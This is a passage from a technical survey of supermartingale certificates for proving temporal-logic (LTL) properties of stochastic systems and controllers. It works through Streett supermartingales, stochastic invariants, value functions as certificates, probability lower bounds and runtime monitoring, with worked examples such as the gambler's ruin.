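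The difference can produce a false proof. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin at every step, and the automaton guesses each toss in advance and stops after a wrong guess. Every state it visits before stopping is accepting. For any sequence of tosses, some sequence of guesses is right throughout, so the automaton accepts every run. If this is the automaton for the negated specification, every run violates the specification. Let V be 1 while the automaton is running and 0 once it has stopped. Whatever the automaton guesses, V falls by ½ on average at each step until the automaton stops. By the ranking argument, it stops with probability one, which could be mistaken for a proof that violations have probability zero.

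Using an automaton for the specification itself avoids false proofs, but it makes some specifications that hold impossible to prove. For example, the gap between the two vehicles with Gaussian noise eventually stays above five metres with probability one. The usual Büchi automaton for this property waits and then jumps to an accepting state, where it can remain only as long as the gap exceeds five metres. But the gap always has some chance of falling below five metres again, so a jump at any moment fails with positive probability.

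A deterministic automaton has exactly one move from each state for each label. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express persistence, so a deterministic automaton for all of LTL needs a richer acceptance condition. A deterministic Streett automaton has a finite list of pairs (A, B) of sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Each pair corresponds to one of Manna and Pnueli's clauses "GF p or FG q", where B is the set of states where p holds and A is the set where q fails. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Streett automaton, but in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

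*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which behave deterministically after reaching an accepting state. Its certificates also cover probabilities below one.

### The Streett supermartingale

Let A and B now be sets of states of the product system. A Streett supermartingale for the pair (A, B) is a function V ≥ 0 such that, for some constants ε > 0 and M > 0,

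- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state in A but not in B,
- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) + M at every state in B,
- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) at every other state.

V decreases by at least ε on average at each step in A, and it can increase on average only at a visit to B. Since V cannot fall below zero, with probability one a run does not keep visiting A forever without returning to B.

The formal proof uses a convergence theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Suppose V_t, U_t and R_t are nonnegative random sequences whose values at time t depend only on what has happened so far, and

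E[V_{t+1} | past] ≤ V_t − U_t + R_t.

Then, with probability one, on every run where the R_t have a finite sum, V_t converges and the U_t have a finite sum. An ordinary supermartingale is the case where U_t and R_t are always zero.

To apply the theorem, let U_t be ε when the state is in A but not in B, and 0 otherwise. Let R_t be M when the state is in B, and 0 otherwise. If a run visits B only finitely often, the R_t have a finite sum. The U_t then have a finite sum as well, so the run visits A only finitely often. The Streett condition therefore holds with probability one.

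The freezing argument used for ranking supermartingales also gives a numerical bound. If we freeze the process at its (k + 1)th visit to B, the expected increases in V before that visit total at most kM, so the expected number of steps in A outside B before that visit is at most (V(x0) + kM)/ε.

An example of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy has one integer variable x, which starts at 0. The first step goes to 1 or −1 with equal probability. From a positive number, x increases by 1 at each step, and from a negative number it decreases by 2. The system thus lists either all the positive integers or all the negative odd ones. The specification is

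GF(x even) or FG(x negative),

so A contains the numbers that are not negative, and B contains the even numbers. Let V be 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers.

| State | Next state | Requirement | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and odd | Even | Fall by at least ε | −1 |
| Zero, or positive and even | Odd | Rise by at most M | +1 |
| Negative and odd | Odd | No rise | 0 |

All the conditions hold with ε = M = 1, so the specification holds with probability one.

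The 2016 rules cannot prove this. The properties "x is even infinitely often" and "x is eventually always negative" each hold with probability only ½, so the first has no recurrence certificate and the second has no persistence certificate. In this small example one could treat the two outcomes of the first step separately, but in most systems no single step determines which alternative the run will satisfy.

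The simpler properties are special cases:

| Property | A | B | What the conditions become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach T | Automaton still waiting for T | Empty | A ranking supermartingale until T |
| Visit T infinitely often | All states | T | The 2016 recurrence rule |
| Stay in T from some time on | States outside T | Empty | The 2016 persistence rule |
| Never enter an unsafe set | Automaton's "violated" state | Empty | A region that excludes the "violated" state |

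If the automaton has several pairs, each pair gets its own function V. This works because finitely many events that each have probability one also occur together with probability one. Lower probabilities would be harder to combine this way, since two events that each have probability 0.9 might occur together with probability only 0.8.

### Supporting invariants

The safety case shows that the conditions cannot always hold everywhere. After an unsafe state, the automaton moves to its "violated" state and stays there. That state belongs to A, so V would have to fall by ε at every step forever, which a nonnegative function cannot do.

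The remedy is a supporting invariant, a region I that contains the initial states and that, with probability one, the process never leaves. V then has to be nonnegative and meet its conditions only on I. If I excludes the "violated" state, V no longer has to meet the impossible requirement.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy illustrate this with the system

x' = κx + w, x0 = 100,

where w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and κ is a parameter that the designer may choose. The state must eventually settle between −1 and 1, and it must never fall below −1. The automaton has three states. It is in state 1 if the last value it read was in the band, in state 0 if that value was above the band (or if it has read nothing yet), and permanently in state 2 once it has read a value below −1. The only pair has A = {0, 2} and B empty.

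With κ = 0.5, the following region is a supporting invariant:

- in state 0, −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 100,
- in state 1, −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9,
- in state 2, no values of x at all.

Halving a number that is at least −0.2 and adding noise of magnitude at most 0.1 gives a number that is still at least −0.2, so x never gets close to −1. The automaton enters or stays in state 1 only after reading a value of at most 1, so the next value is at most 0.6.

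A simple certificate is V = x + 1 in state 0 and V = 0 in state 1. When x > 1, the automaton stays in state 0 and V falls by x/2 on average, which is more than 0.5. When x ≤ 1, the automaton moves to state 1 and V falls from at least 0.8 to 0. The conditions therefore hold with ε = 0.5, and V(x0)/ε bounds the expected number of steps outside state 1 by 202, while the true number is eight. Without the invariant, V would be negative for x < −1, and no choice of V could satisfy the conditions in state 2.

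A supporting invariant is as strict a requirement as safety with probability one. If the noise were Gaussian, x would eventually fall below −1, and no invariant could exclude state 2.

### Searching with templates

To find V automatically, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy give each automaton state a template, which is a polynomial or piecewise linear function with unknown coefficients. If the post-expectation is also a polynomial in x, each condition requires one polynomial inequality to hold throughout a region. They can then search for suitable coefficients with Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver decides whether any values of the unknowns satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. For polynomial templates, the method is complete in the limited sense that, given enough time, it finds a certificate of the chosen form if one exists.

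Piecewise linear templates allow a faster search. In the controller example, take V = ax + b in state 0. For x between 1 and 100, V falls by enough if

a(1 − κ)x ≥ ε.

A linear inequality that holds at both ends of an interval also holds in between, so two constraints on the coefficients replace infinitely many. In higher dimensions, Farkas' lemma also replaces infinitely many constraints with finitely many. If κ is known, the constraints are linear in a and ε, and linear programming can solve them. If κ is also unknown, the product aκ makes them quadratic, as do unknown boundaries for the supporting invariant. With quadratic constraints, a single search can return a controller, an invariant and a certificate. The reported times range from 0.09 to 28.93 seconds per benchmark.

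Templates work better for simple controllers than for neural ones. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, and each piece adds constraints.

The template can also rule out certificates that are easy to write down. In *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) give the example of a loop that runs while x ≥ 0 and subtracts 1 from x in the first round, 2 in the second, and so on. The linear function x falls by at least 1 per round but becomes negative when the loop ends. The function max(x + 1, 0) is never negative but is not linear.

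Simply allowing negative values at the end would be unsound. Takisaka and colleagues give a counterexample in which x starts at 0 and the loop runs while x ≥ 0. In round n, x drops to −2^(n+1) with probability 2^−(n+1) and otherwise stays at 0. The expected fall is 1 in every round because the drops become larger as they become rarer, yet the loop ends with probability at most ½. They prove that this cannot happen with polynomial certificates for programs whose random numbers come from distributions with bounded support. Their relaxed certificates raised the success rate on 170 synthetic polynomial programs by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points.

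They also describe how to divide a difficult search. If no single V works for the pair (A, B), one can choose a part A' of A and find one certificate for (A', B) and another for (A without A', B ∪ A'). On a run that visits B only finitely often, the first certificate shows that the run visits A' only finitely often. The run then visits B ∪ A' only finitely often, so the second certificate shows that it also visits the rest of A only finitely often. A program can therefore certify as much of A as it can and continue with the remainder.

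The constant M causes a different kind of failure. In *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, Kura and Unno (2025) consider a deterministic program that counts down from n, raises n by 1 and starts again. It returns to the start of the countdown infinitely often, but no Streett supermartingale proves this. V may rise by at most M at each return and must fall by at least ε at each step of the countdown. Over k rounds, the total rise is at most proportional to k, while the total fall grows in proportion to k², so V would eventually become negative.

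Kura and Unno solve this by dropping the condition on B. The rule is still sound because V is finite whenever the process leaves B, so V/ε bounds the expected number of steps in A before the next visit to B. For the countdown, the number of steps left plus one is a certificate. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) look for rules that can prove every true property on countable state spaces.

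### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function of the state along with the policy, and this function could make the search unnecessary. It estimates the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show that for suitable rewards the value function V contains a Streett supermartingale, the certificate W.

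Their first design gives a reward of 1 at every state in B. It also gives a reward of 1 wherever the process is certain never to visit A or B again. Call the set of all rewarded states U. No discounted sum of such rewards can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so

W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is never negative.

For the other conditions, consider a state outside U. It earns nothing until the process reaches U, say after τ steps, so its value is the expected value on arrival discounted τ times. One step later, only τ − 1 discounts remain. The value therefore rises on average as the process approaches U, and W falls. The value on arrival is at least 1, because the process collects a reward immediately. If the expected arrival time from a state in A outside B is at most H, it follows that W falls there by at least

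ε = (1 − γ)γ^(H−1).

At states from which the process never visits A or B again, V stays at its maximum and W stays at zero. Abate and colleagues use the version of the certificate without a condition on B. W also meets the 2024 condition, because it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) and so cannot rise by more than 1/(1 − γ).

In the integer example, the even numbers earn a reward because they belong to B, and the negative odd numbers because the system never leaves them. Positive odd numbers earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, this gives

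| State | Value V | Certificate W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.63 | 2.37 |
| Positive and odd | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Positive and even | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Negative and odd | 10 | 0 |

W falls by 0.53 at each positive odd number and stays at zero on the negative ones, as required. This certificate differs from the one found by hand but proves the same property.

The theorem requires a single bound H on the expected arrival time that holds for every state of the supporting invariant that is in A but not in B. This assumption is unavoidable for certificates of this kind because W is at most 1/(1 − γ). If W falls by ε per step on average, the expected arrival time is therefore at most 1/((1 − γ)ε) from any state.

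The running example x' = 0.5x + w violates the assumption. Gaussian noise can push the state arbitrarily far out, and the time to return to |x| ≤ 0.2 grows with the logarithm of the distance. The function x² still proves recurrence because it is unbounded. If we truncate the noise at |w| ≤ 0.5, the state stays between −1 and 1, a bound H exists, and the value function also proves recurrence.

### A reward that needs only the specification

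The first design requires knowing the states from which the process will never visit A or B again, and finding them is usually as hard as verifying the property. The exception is recurrence, where A contains every state and only the target earns a reward. This exception matters in practice because many methods for training policies on LTL tasks use limit-deterministic automata. With these, the policy learns which guesses to make, and the remaining requirement is recurrence.

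The first design also fails for some persistence properties. If we ignore collisions, the gap between the simplified vehicles equals 3 metres only finitely often with probability one. But a return to 3 metres is possible from every gap, so no state has a reward, V is zero everywhere and W is constant. Abate and colleagues remark that reaching U with probability one is equivalent to satisfying the Streett condition with probability one. That is true for finite systems but can fail for infinite ones, as in this example.

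Their second design avoids the problem. States in B earn a reward r_B, states in A outside B incur a penalty r_A, and all other states earn nothing. The discount applies only at states in A or B, so a long stretch elsewhere does not change the value. The certificate is

W = r_B/(1 − γ) − V.

The proof assumes that, from every state of the supporting invariant, the expected number of steps in A before the next visit to B is at most H. The reward must also be large enough compared with the penalty:

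r_B/r_A ≥ (γ^−(H+1) − 1)/(1 − γ).

W then falls by at least r_A γ^H on A outside B, and it stays the same on average outside A and B.

For the vehicles, let A be the single gap of 3 metres and B the empty set. The expected number of visits to 3 metres is at most 3 from any starting gap, so H = 3. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, W is a constant plus a function that equals 2.5 for gaps up to 3 metres and halves with each further metre. At 3 metres the function's expected next value is about 1.67, a fall of 0.83, and at every other gap the function stays the same on average. Above 3 metres the function is a multiple of 2^(3−g), the barrier that bounded the probability of a near miss in the same example.

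The required ratio of reward to penalty can become very large. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it is 8.4 for H = 7, 176 for H = 100 and 2.3 million for H = 1,000. Raising γ to 0.9999 reduces the ratio for H = 1,000 to about 1,050. Discounting only at some states also weakens the usual convergence arguments for learning algorithms, and Abate and colleagues leave open how much this matters in practice.

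### Exact values on a grid

Abate and colleagues ran their experiments in a maze of 20 by 20 cells with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6, while staying put always succeeds. Letters label zones of the maze, and h marks holes that some specifications forbid. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability one and one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations, then checked the certificate's conditions at every reachable state of the product system.

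| Specification | Automaton states | Streett pairs | Probability under the failing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F b | 2 | 1 | 0.176 |
| F b and G not h | 3 | 1 | 0.453 |
| FG e and G not h | 3 | 2 | 0.105 |
| GF b | 2 | 1 | 0.217 |
| GF a and GF b and G not h | 6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| If GF (a or b), then FG not e | 7 | 2 | 0.021 |
| F(c and F(d and GF a and GF b)) and G not h | 6 | 1 | 0.077 |
| If GF a, then GF (b or c) | 3 | 1 | 0.074 |

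The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and invalid for all eight failing ones. PRISM, a tool that computes satisfaction probabilities exactly for finite systems, independently confirmed which policies satisfied their specifications. The results support the theorems but do not yet show a practical benefit, since PRISM can already verify policies on a maze of this size. The method is meant for continuous state spaces, but the paper includes no experiments on them.

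### From exact to learned values

The theorems concern the exact value function, whereas reinforcement learning produces an estimate, usually a neural network. Small errors matter because the margins are narrow. In the first design with γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the guaranteed fall in W is only 0.0037, although W can be as large as 100. Errors of 0.002 at the present and next states can cancel that fall. The second design has no margin outside A and B, where W must stay exactly level on average, so an error in the wrong direction at a single state is enough to violate the condition.

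A learned W therefore needs the same kind of check as any other candidate. The verifier has to bound the post-expectation of W over the whole supporting invariant, which requires a model of the dynamics and the noise. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds even if W is a poor estimate of the value function. If it fails, the cause may be the policy, the estimate or a violated assumption such as the bound H. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct errors in the estimate, and they leave the search for the supporting invariant to other methods.

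They wrote in May 2026 that no data-driven method existed for computing supermartingale certificates for ω-regular properties. Neural methods covered only termination, reachability, stability and reach-avoid. None seems to have appeared since, though several related methods come close:

- Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, had already extended closure certificates to systems with neural controllers and noise, and tested a prototype on several benchmarks. Their certificates are functions of two states rather than one.
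- Nadali and colleagues do learn from samples, but only for systems without noise. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), from July, still discusses data-driven closure certificates under deterministic systems.
- Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, published in October, work with a deployed system whose dynamics are unknown. They test an existing certificate, which can be a Streett supermartingale, but do not compute a new one.

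The monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues is meant for cases where the model behind the certificate may be wrong. In one of their examples, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability ¾ and slips back 0.01 with probability ¼. The distance is a ranking supermartingale that falls by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor tests this claim by betting against it. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each step. A slip raises its wealth by ¾ of the stake, and a forward step lowers it by ¼ of the stake.

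If the certificate's condition holds, the monitor's wealth cannot grow on average, whatever it stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A monitor that sounds an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. If the robot comes to a slope where it slips more often, then with a suitable stake the wealth tends to grow until the alarm sounds.

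An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but the property may still hold. If the slope raises the probability of slipping to at most 0.35, the distance still falls by at least 0.003 per step on average, and the robot reaches its target with probability one. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence for the certificate, since the monitor checks only the states that one run visits.

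## Lower bounds on the probability of a temporal property, 2025

A robot that usually finds its charger may, with small probability, fall down the stairs on the way and never get there. It then satisfies "return to the charger infinitely often" with probability slightly below one. A Streett supermartingale can only prove properties that hold with probability one, so none exists for this robot. Few controllers subject to unbounded noise satisfy their specifications with probability one, and for the rest a lower bound, such as "with probability at least 99.9 per cent", is more useful.

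Two papers from 2025 use the same idea to derive lower bounds on the probability of any LTL property. Suppose the process leaves some region with probability at most 0.1 per cent, and runs that stay in the region satisfy the specification with probability one. The specification then holds with probability at least 99.9 per cent. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, combine such a region with Streett supermartingales, while Henzinger and colleagues combine it with a nondeterministic automaton. The first paper went online in April 2025 and the second in May. Both appeared at CAV 2025, and each describes its certificate as the first for ω-regular properties with probabilities below one.

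### A region the process rarely leaves

A process never leaves a supporting invariant. It may leave a stochastic invariant, but only with at most a stated probability. To prove that a region I is a stochastic invariant, one needs a function V0 ≥ 0 such that

- E[V0(x') | x] ≤ V0(x) at every state in I,
- V0(x) ≥ 1 at every state outside I.

The probability of ever leaving I is then at most V0(x0). This is the barrier certificate for unbounded time, with everything outside I as the unsafe set. Abate and colleagues trace the rule to Kushner (1965).

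A larger region I is harder to leave, but it may contain runs that violate the specification. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* gives an example in which the specification fails with probability one third. In that example, the process has at least a one-third probability of leaving any region that guarantees the specification.

### Properties that ignore the beginning of a run

Abate and colleagues establish when a region of this kind can give a bound close to the true probability for shift-invariant properties. A property is shift-invariant if adding or removing a finite prefix never changes whether a run satisfies it. GF p, FG p and every Streett condition are shift-invariant. F p is not, because a run may visit p at the first step and never again.

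The lower bound is valid for any property, but it may be useless for one that is not shift-invariant. Suppose a process tosses a coin at the start. On heads it visits state a and then moves to state c, and on tails it goes straight to c. It then stays in c forever. F a holds with probability ½, but no region gives a positive bound. If the region includes c, the runs that go straight to c stay inside it and violate F a. If the region leaves out c, every run leaves it.

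The product system solves this problem because the automaton records whether the run has visited a. The product system has two copies of c, so the region can include one and leave out the other. F a becomes "the automaton is in its 'visited' state infinitely often", which is shift-invariant. Every LTL formula becomes a Streett condition on the product system in the same way, so the theory covers all of LTL.

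### Why a good region always exists

Let L be a shift-invariant property that holds with probability P. Abate and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a region I such that

- runs that stay in I satisfy L with probability one,
- the probability of staying in I is at least P − ε.

If the system has finitely many states, some region achieves exactly P.

The proof uses h(x), the probability that a run starting from x satisfies L. Since L does not depend on the beginning of a run, h(x_n) is the probability that the run satisfies L, given its first n steps. Lévy's 0–1 law implies that, with probability one, h(x_n) converges to 1 as n grows if the run satisfies L and to 0 if it does not.

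The sequence h(x_n) is also a nonnegative martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. So once it reaches 0, it stays there. On a run that satisfies L, h tends to 1, so it is positive at every step and its lowest value along the run is positive.

Let I_k be the set of states where h is at least 1/k. On a run that stays in I_k, h does not tend to 0, so the run satisfies L. Conversely, almost every run that satisfies L stays in I_k for some k. The probability of staying in I_k therefore rises to P as k grows. If there are finitely many states, h has a smallest positive value, so the probability of staying in the region where h is positive is exactly P.

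The theorem guarantees that a good region exists but does not help find it, because h is the unknown probability to be bounded.

### The gambler's ruin

Abate and colleagues illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with 10 coins and stops at 0. In each round, the gambler wins one coin with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The property is that the gambler eventually reaches 0. Its probability is (49/51)^10, or about 0.670, which is below 1 because the odds slightly favour the gambler, whose fortune may grow forever.

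For the region, take all fortunes below some level y. The function

V0(x) = (1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^y)

is the exact probability of reaching y before 0. It stays the same on average at each step and equals 1 at y, so it meets both conditions. With y = 50, V0(10) is 0.381, which gives a lower bound of 0.619.

It remains to show that a gambler who never reaches y is eventually ruined. The ranking function is V1(x) = y − x, the distance to the upper edge of the region. It uses the distance to y, even though the target is 0, because the fortune rises by 0.02 per round on average. V1 therefore falls by 0.02 per round on average, so the gambler cannot stay strictly between 0 and y forever. A gambler who never reaches y must then reach 0.

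| Region | Certified probability | Shortfall | Bound on expected rounds until 0 or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0.619 | 0.052 | 2,000 |
| Below 100 | 0.664 | 0.006 | 4,500 |
| Below 200 | 0.6702 | 0.0001 | 9,500 |

The shortfall is the probability that the gambler first reaches y and later loses everything. The proof counts such runs as failures, although they satisfy the property. The probability of falling from y to 0 is (49/51)^y, so the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the region widens. But it never reaches zero, because a region that guarantees ruin must leave out some level above 10, and ruin is still possible from there. The ε in the theorem is therefore necessary for this infinite system.

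### Bounds for every LTL formula

The certificate for a general formula consists of a region I in the product system, a function V0 that proves that I is a stochastic invariant, and a Streett supermartingale for each pair (A, B) of the automaton. The Streett supermartingales need to meet their conditions only on I. The specification then holds with probability at least 1 − V0(x0).

The proof freezes the process when it leaves I and treats all states outside I as part of B. V stays constant once the process is frozen, so the Streett conditions hold everywhere. With probability one, a run therefore either satisfies the original pair or leaves I. Using several pairs does not weaken the bound, because they share one region and the proof counts the probability of leaving it only once.

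In the running example, x' = 0.5x + w with Gaussian noise, the state starts at 0.5. Suppose it must reach |x| ≤ 0.2 without first entering |x| ≥ 1, and then return to |x| ≤ 0.2 infinitely often. No probability-one certificate exists, since the noise can carry the state into the unsafe set at the first step. A reach-avoid certificate covers only the first arrival. The combined certificate needs two functions:

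- V0 = exp(25(x² − 1)) before the first arrival and 0 afterwards. This is the earlier exponential reach-avoid certificate, rescaled to equal 1 at the edge of the unsafe set, and it starts at exp(−18.75).
- V1 = x², the earlier recurrence certificate for the same target.

The specification as a whole therefore has a failure probability below one in 100 million. If the state had to avoid |x| ≥ 1 forever, the probability of satisfying the specification would be zero, so no certificate could give a positive lower bound.

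The same method also gives upper bounds, because subtracting a lower bound for the negated formula from 1 gives an upper bound for the original. For example, suppose the gambler starts with 50 coins and the formula requires the fortune to eventually stay at 100 or more forever, without dropping below 10 before then. The paper's certificate for this formula gives a lower bound of 0.806, which is the exact probability. A certificate for the negation gives an upper bound of 0.83 with a region below 100 and 0.81 with a region below 200.

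The lower bound in this example depends only on V0, so the Streett part can be extremely weak without affecting it. Abate and colleagues use V1 = 1 − e^(−x), which falls by as little as 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ per step at a fortune of 100. That decrease is enough for the proof, but the resulting bound on the expected number of steps before the fortune settles above 100 is about 5 × 10⁴³. The function 0.98^x proves the same property and lowers that bound to about 14,000.

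*Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) uses the same lower bound, one minus the expected initial value of V0, for systems in continuous time.

### An automaton that may guess

Henzinger and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead of Streett automata. Such an automaton has two parts. In the first, it may choose between several moves. In the second, which contains the accepting states and which it can never leave, each label allows exactly one move. For FG a, the states "waiting", "committed" and "failed" are enough. While waiting, the automaton may commit whenever a holds. The committed state is accepting, but the first step without a moves the automaton permanently to the failed state.

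The automaton's guesses are a problem for probability-one proofs, since committing too early may fail. They are less of a problem for lower bounds, because the automaton can delay committing until failure is unlikely. The certificate, called a limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingale, must specify a rule for the guesses that depends only on the present state of the product system. Any such rule gives a valid lower bound, since every accepted run satisfies the specification regardless of which guesses led to acceptance, but a poor rule gives a loose bound. For example, if the automaton never commits, the bound for FG a is zero.

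The certificate has a safety part V_safe and a liveness part V_live. V_safe is negative at the start and nonnegative at automaton states from which acceptance is impossible, such as "failed". The region where it is negative is the stochastic invariant. V_live is the recurrence certificate of Chakarov and colleagues with the accepting states as its target, and its conditions need to hold only in this region. It proves that, with probability one, a run either visits accepting states infinitely often or leaves the region.

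Both parts must use the same rule for the guesses, or the method would prove false claims. Suppose a fair coin is tossed at every step and the property is "eventually always heads", which has probability zero. If the automaton waits forever, it never fails, so the safety part succeeds with probability one. If it commits at the first head, it either stays in the accepting state forever or fails and leaves the region, so the liveness part succeeds too. Combining the two would prove that the property holds with probability one. The definition prevents this by requiring a single move at each state that satisfies both sets of conditions.

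### An exponential bound for bounded steps

V_safe differs from a barrier certificate in that it must fall by at least ε on average at every step inside the region. Its change in a single step must also lie in a fixed interval of length M, whatever the noise does. If V_safe starts at or below η < 0, the probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most

exp(8ηε/M²).

The bound follows from Ville's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables. Let θ = 8ε/M². By the lemma, one step multiplies exp(θV_safe) on average by at most

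exp(−θε + θ²M²/8) = 1.

So exp(θV_safe) is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at or below exp(θη) and is at least 1 once V_safe reaches 0. This makes it a V0 of the kind that Abate and colleagues use. Their rule can therefore match this bound on the same region, and a better choice of V0 may improve on it.

The simplified vehicles show how the parts fit together. The gap starts at 6 metres and grows by one metre with probability 2/3 or shrinks by one metre with probability 1/3. Ignoring collisions, the requirement is that the gap eventually stay above 5 metres. Let the automaton wait until the gap g reaches 50 metres and then commit. Suitable functions are

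| Automaton state | V_safe | V_live |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −19 − g/2 | 51 − g |
| Committed | 6 − g | 0 |

V_safe starts at −22 and falls by at least 1/6 per step on average. No step changes it by more than 1, so M = 2. The failure probability is therefore at most exp(−7.33), which gives a certified probability of 99.93 per cent. The true risk of failure once the automaton has committed is much lower, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Waiting until the gap is 100 metres before committing lowers the bound on failure to about 1.6 in 10 million. Waiting for a larger gap can certify any probability below one, but not one itself.

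### What the conditions rule out

The bounded-step condition excludes Gaussian noise whenever V_safe is a polynomial that depends on the noisy variables, because a large enough disturbance can change its value by any amount. The method of Abate and colleagues does not require this condition, which is why it works on the running example.

The requirement that V_safe keep falling is even more restrictive. It applies at accepting states too, so V_safe has to fall for as long as the run stays in the region. But V_safe is a polynomial, so it has a lowest value when the state stays within bounds and cannot keep falling. By the ranking argument, the process would then leave the region with probability one, contradicting the exponential bound. As printed, the conditions therefore cannot certify any positive probability for a controller that keeps its state within bounds, as many controllers are meant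 to do. They also fail for the gambler's ruin, where V_safe cannot keep falling because a ruined gambler stays at 0 forever.

Henzinger and colleagues say that their certificates are incomplete, but they do not discuss this case. In their own example the state drifts towards minus infinity, so V_safe can fall forever. Replacing V_safe with the V0 of Abate and colleagues would fix the problem, because the rest of the proof needs only the region and a bound on the probability of leaving it.

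The theorem of Abate and colleagues guarantees a region with a nearly exact bound, but Streett supermartingales may not exist on that region, as in the countdown program of Kura and Unno. The 2026 work on complete certificates solves this problem for countable state spaces.

### Experiments in one dimension

Both papers automate the search with polynomial templates and an SMT solver. Abate and colleagues report the ranges below, where x is the gambler's fortune or the position of a similar random walk. The true values follow from standard formulas for random walks.

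| Property | Start | Degree | Certified range | True probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF(x = 0) | 10 | 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 0.670 | 9 s |
| GF(x = 0) | 10 | 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 0.670 | 88 s |
| (x ≥ 10) U (x ≥ 100) | 50 | 2 | 0.610 to 1.000 | 0.828 | 5 s |
| (x ≥ 10) U (x ≥ 100) | 50 | 5 | 0.807 to 0.880 | 0.828 | 59 s |
| If GF(x ≤ 6), then GF(x ≤ 0) | 5 | 2 | 0.166 to 0.166 | 1/6 | 8 s |
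| If GF(x < 10), then GF(x > 100) | 5 | 2 | 0.250 to 0.250 | 1/4 | 8 s |

The last two results are essentially exact because those walks are fair in the range that matters, so the true probability is a linear function of the position. In the first four rows, the true probability is an exponential function, and polynomial approximations converge to it slowly. For the gambler's ruin, it took 88 seconds to find a polynomial of degree five that gives about as good a bound as the formula for the region below 50. The upper bound of 0.671 is much tighter because the search for it used an exponential template.

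Henzinger and colleagues tested a walk that starts between 2 and 3 and adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1 at each step. The walk stops moving if it passes 100. For GF(x ≤ 0), the solver found V_safe = −9 + (5/16)x with η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, so the failure probability is at most exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The automaton for this property has no failed state, but the safety part is still needed because V_live cannot fall once the walk is stuck above 100.

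The tool certified a probability of at least 0.9999 for six properties of this walk, all with linear functions. It did the same for five properties of a second walk, while also designing that walk's controller. This bound was easy to meet, since the first walk passes 100 with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁴. Search times depended heavily on how the property was written. F(x ≤ 0) took 0.35 seconds, while "F(x ≤ 0) and F(x ≤ 100)" took 172 seconds, although the second clause is already true at the start.

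All of these systems have a single state variable, and their controllers are also simple. In the control experiments of Abate and colleagues, the controller is a single number that sets the probabilities in the random walk. In one experiment, each step succeeds with probability κ and the first failure ends the run. The solver had to find a κ that makes the probability of 19 successes in a row between 0.499 and 0.501, which requires κ ≈ 0.964. Henzinger and colleagues use a linear controller for each automaton state.

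Both theories apply to any fixed neural policy and do not require polynomials, but the automated searches need polynomial expressions for the dynamics and the policy. For a fixed number of automaton states, the size of the problem given to the solver grows roughly as n^d for n state variables and degree d. Henzinger and colleagues report that even the best available solvers had difficulty solving their one-dimensional problems. Abate and colleagues note in their 2026 work on value functions that searches based on constrained optimisation scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces. Neither of the 2025 papers includes an experiment with a neural policy.

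## When a true property is sure to have a certificate, 2018 to 2026

A failed search for a certificate is hard to interpret. The controller may violate the specification, the search may have missed a certificate that exists, or the specification may hold even though no function satisfies the rule, as with Kura and Unno's countdown program and the Streett supermartingale. A complete rule excludes the last possibility because every true property has a certificate under it.

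For reaching a target, ranking supermartingales are complete whenever the expected arrival time is finite, because the expected remaining time falls by exactly 1 per step on average and so serves as the certificate. They don't cover systems that reach the target with probability one but take infinitely long on average, such as the symmetric random walk. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana closed this gap, which they describe as a 40-year-old open question, in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*.

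### Drift and variant

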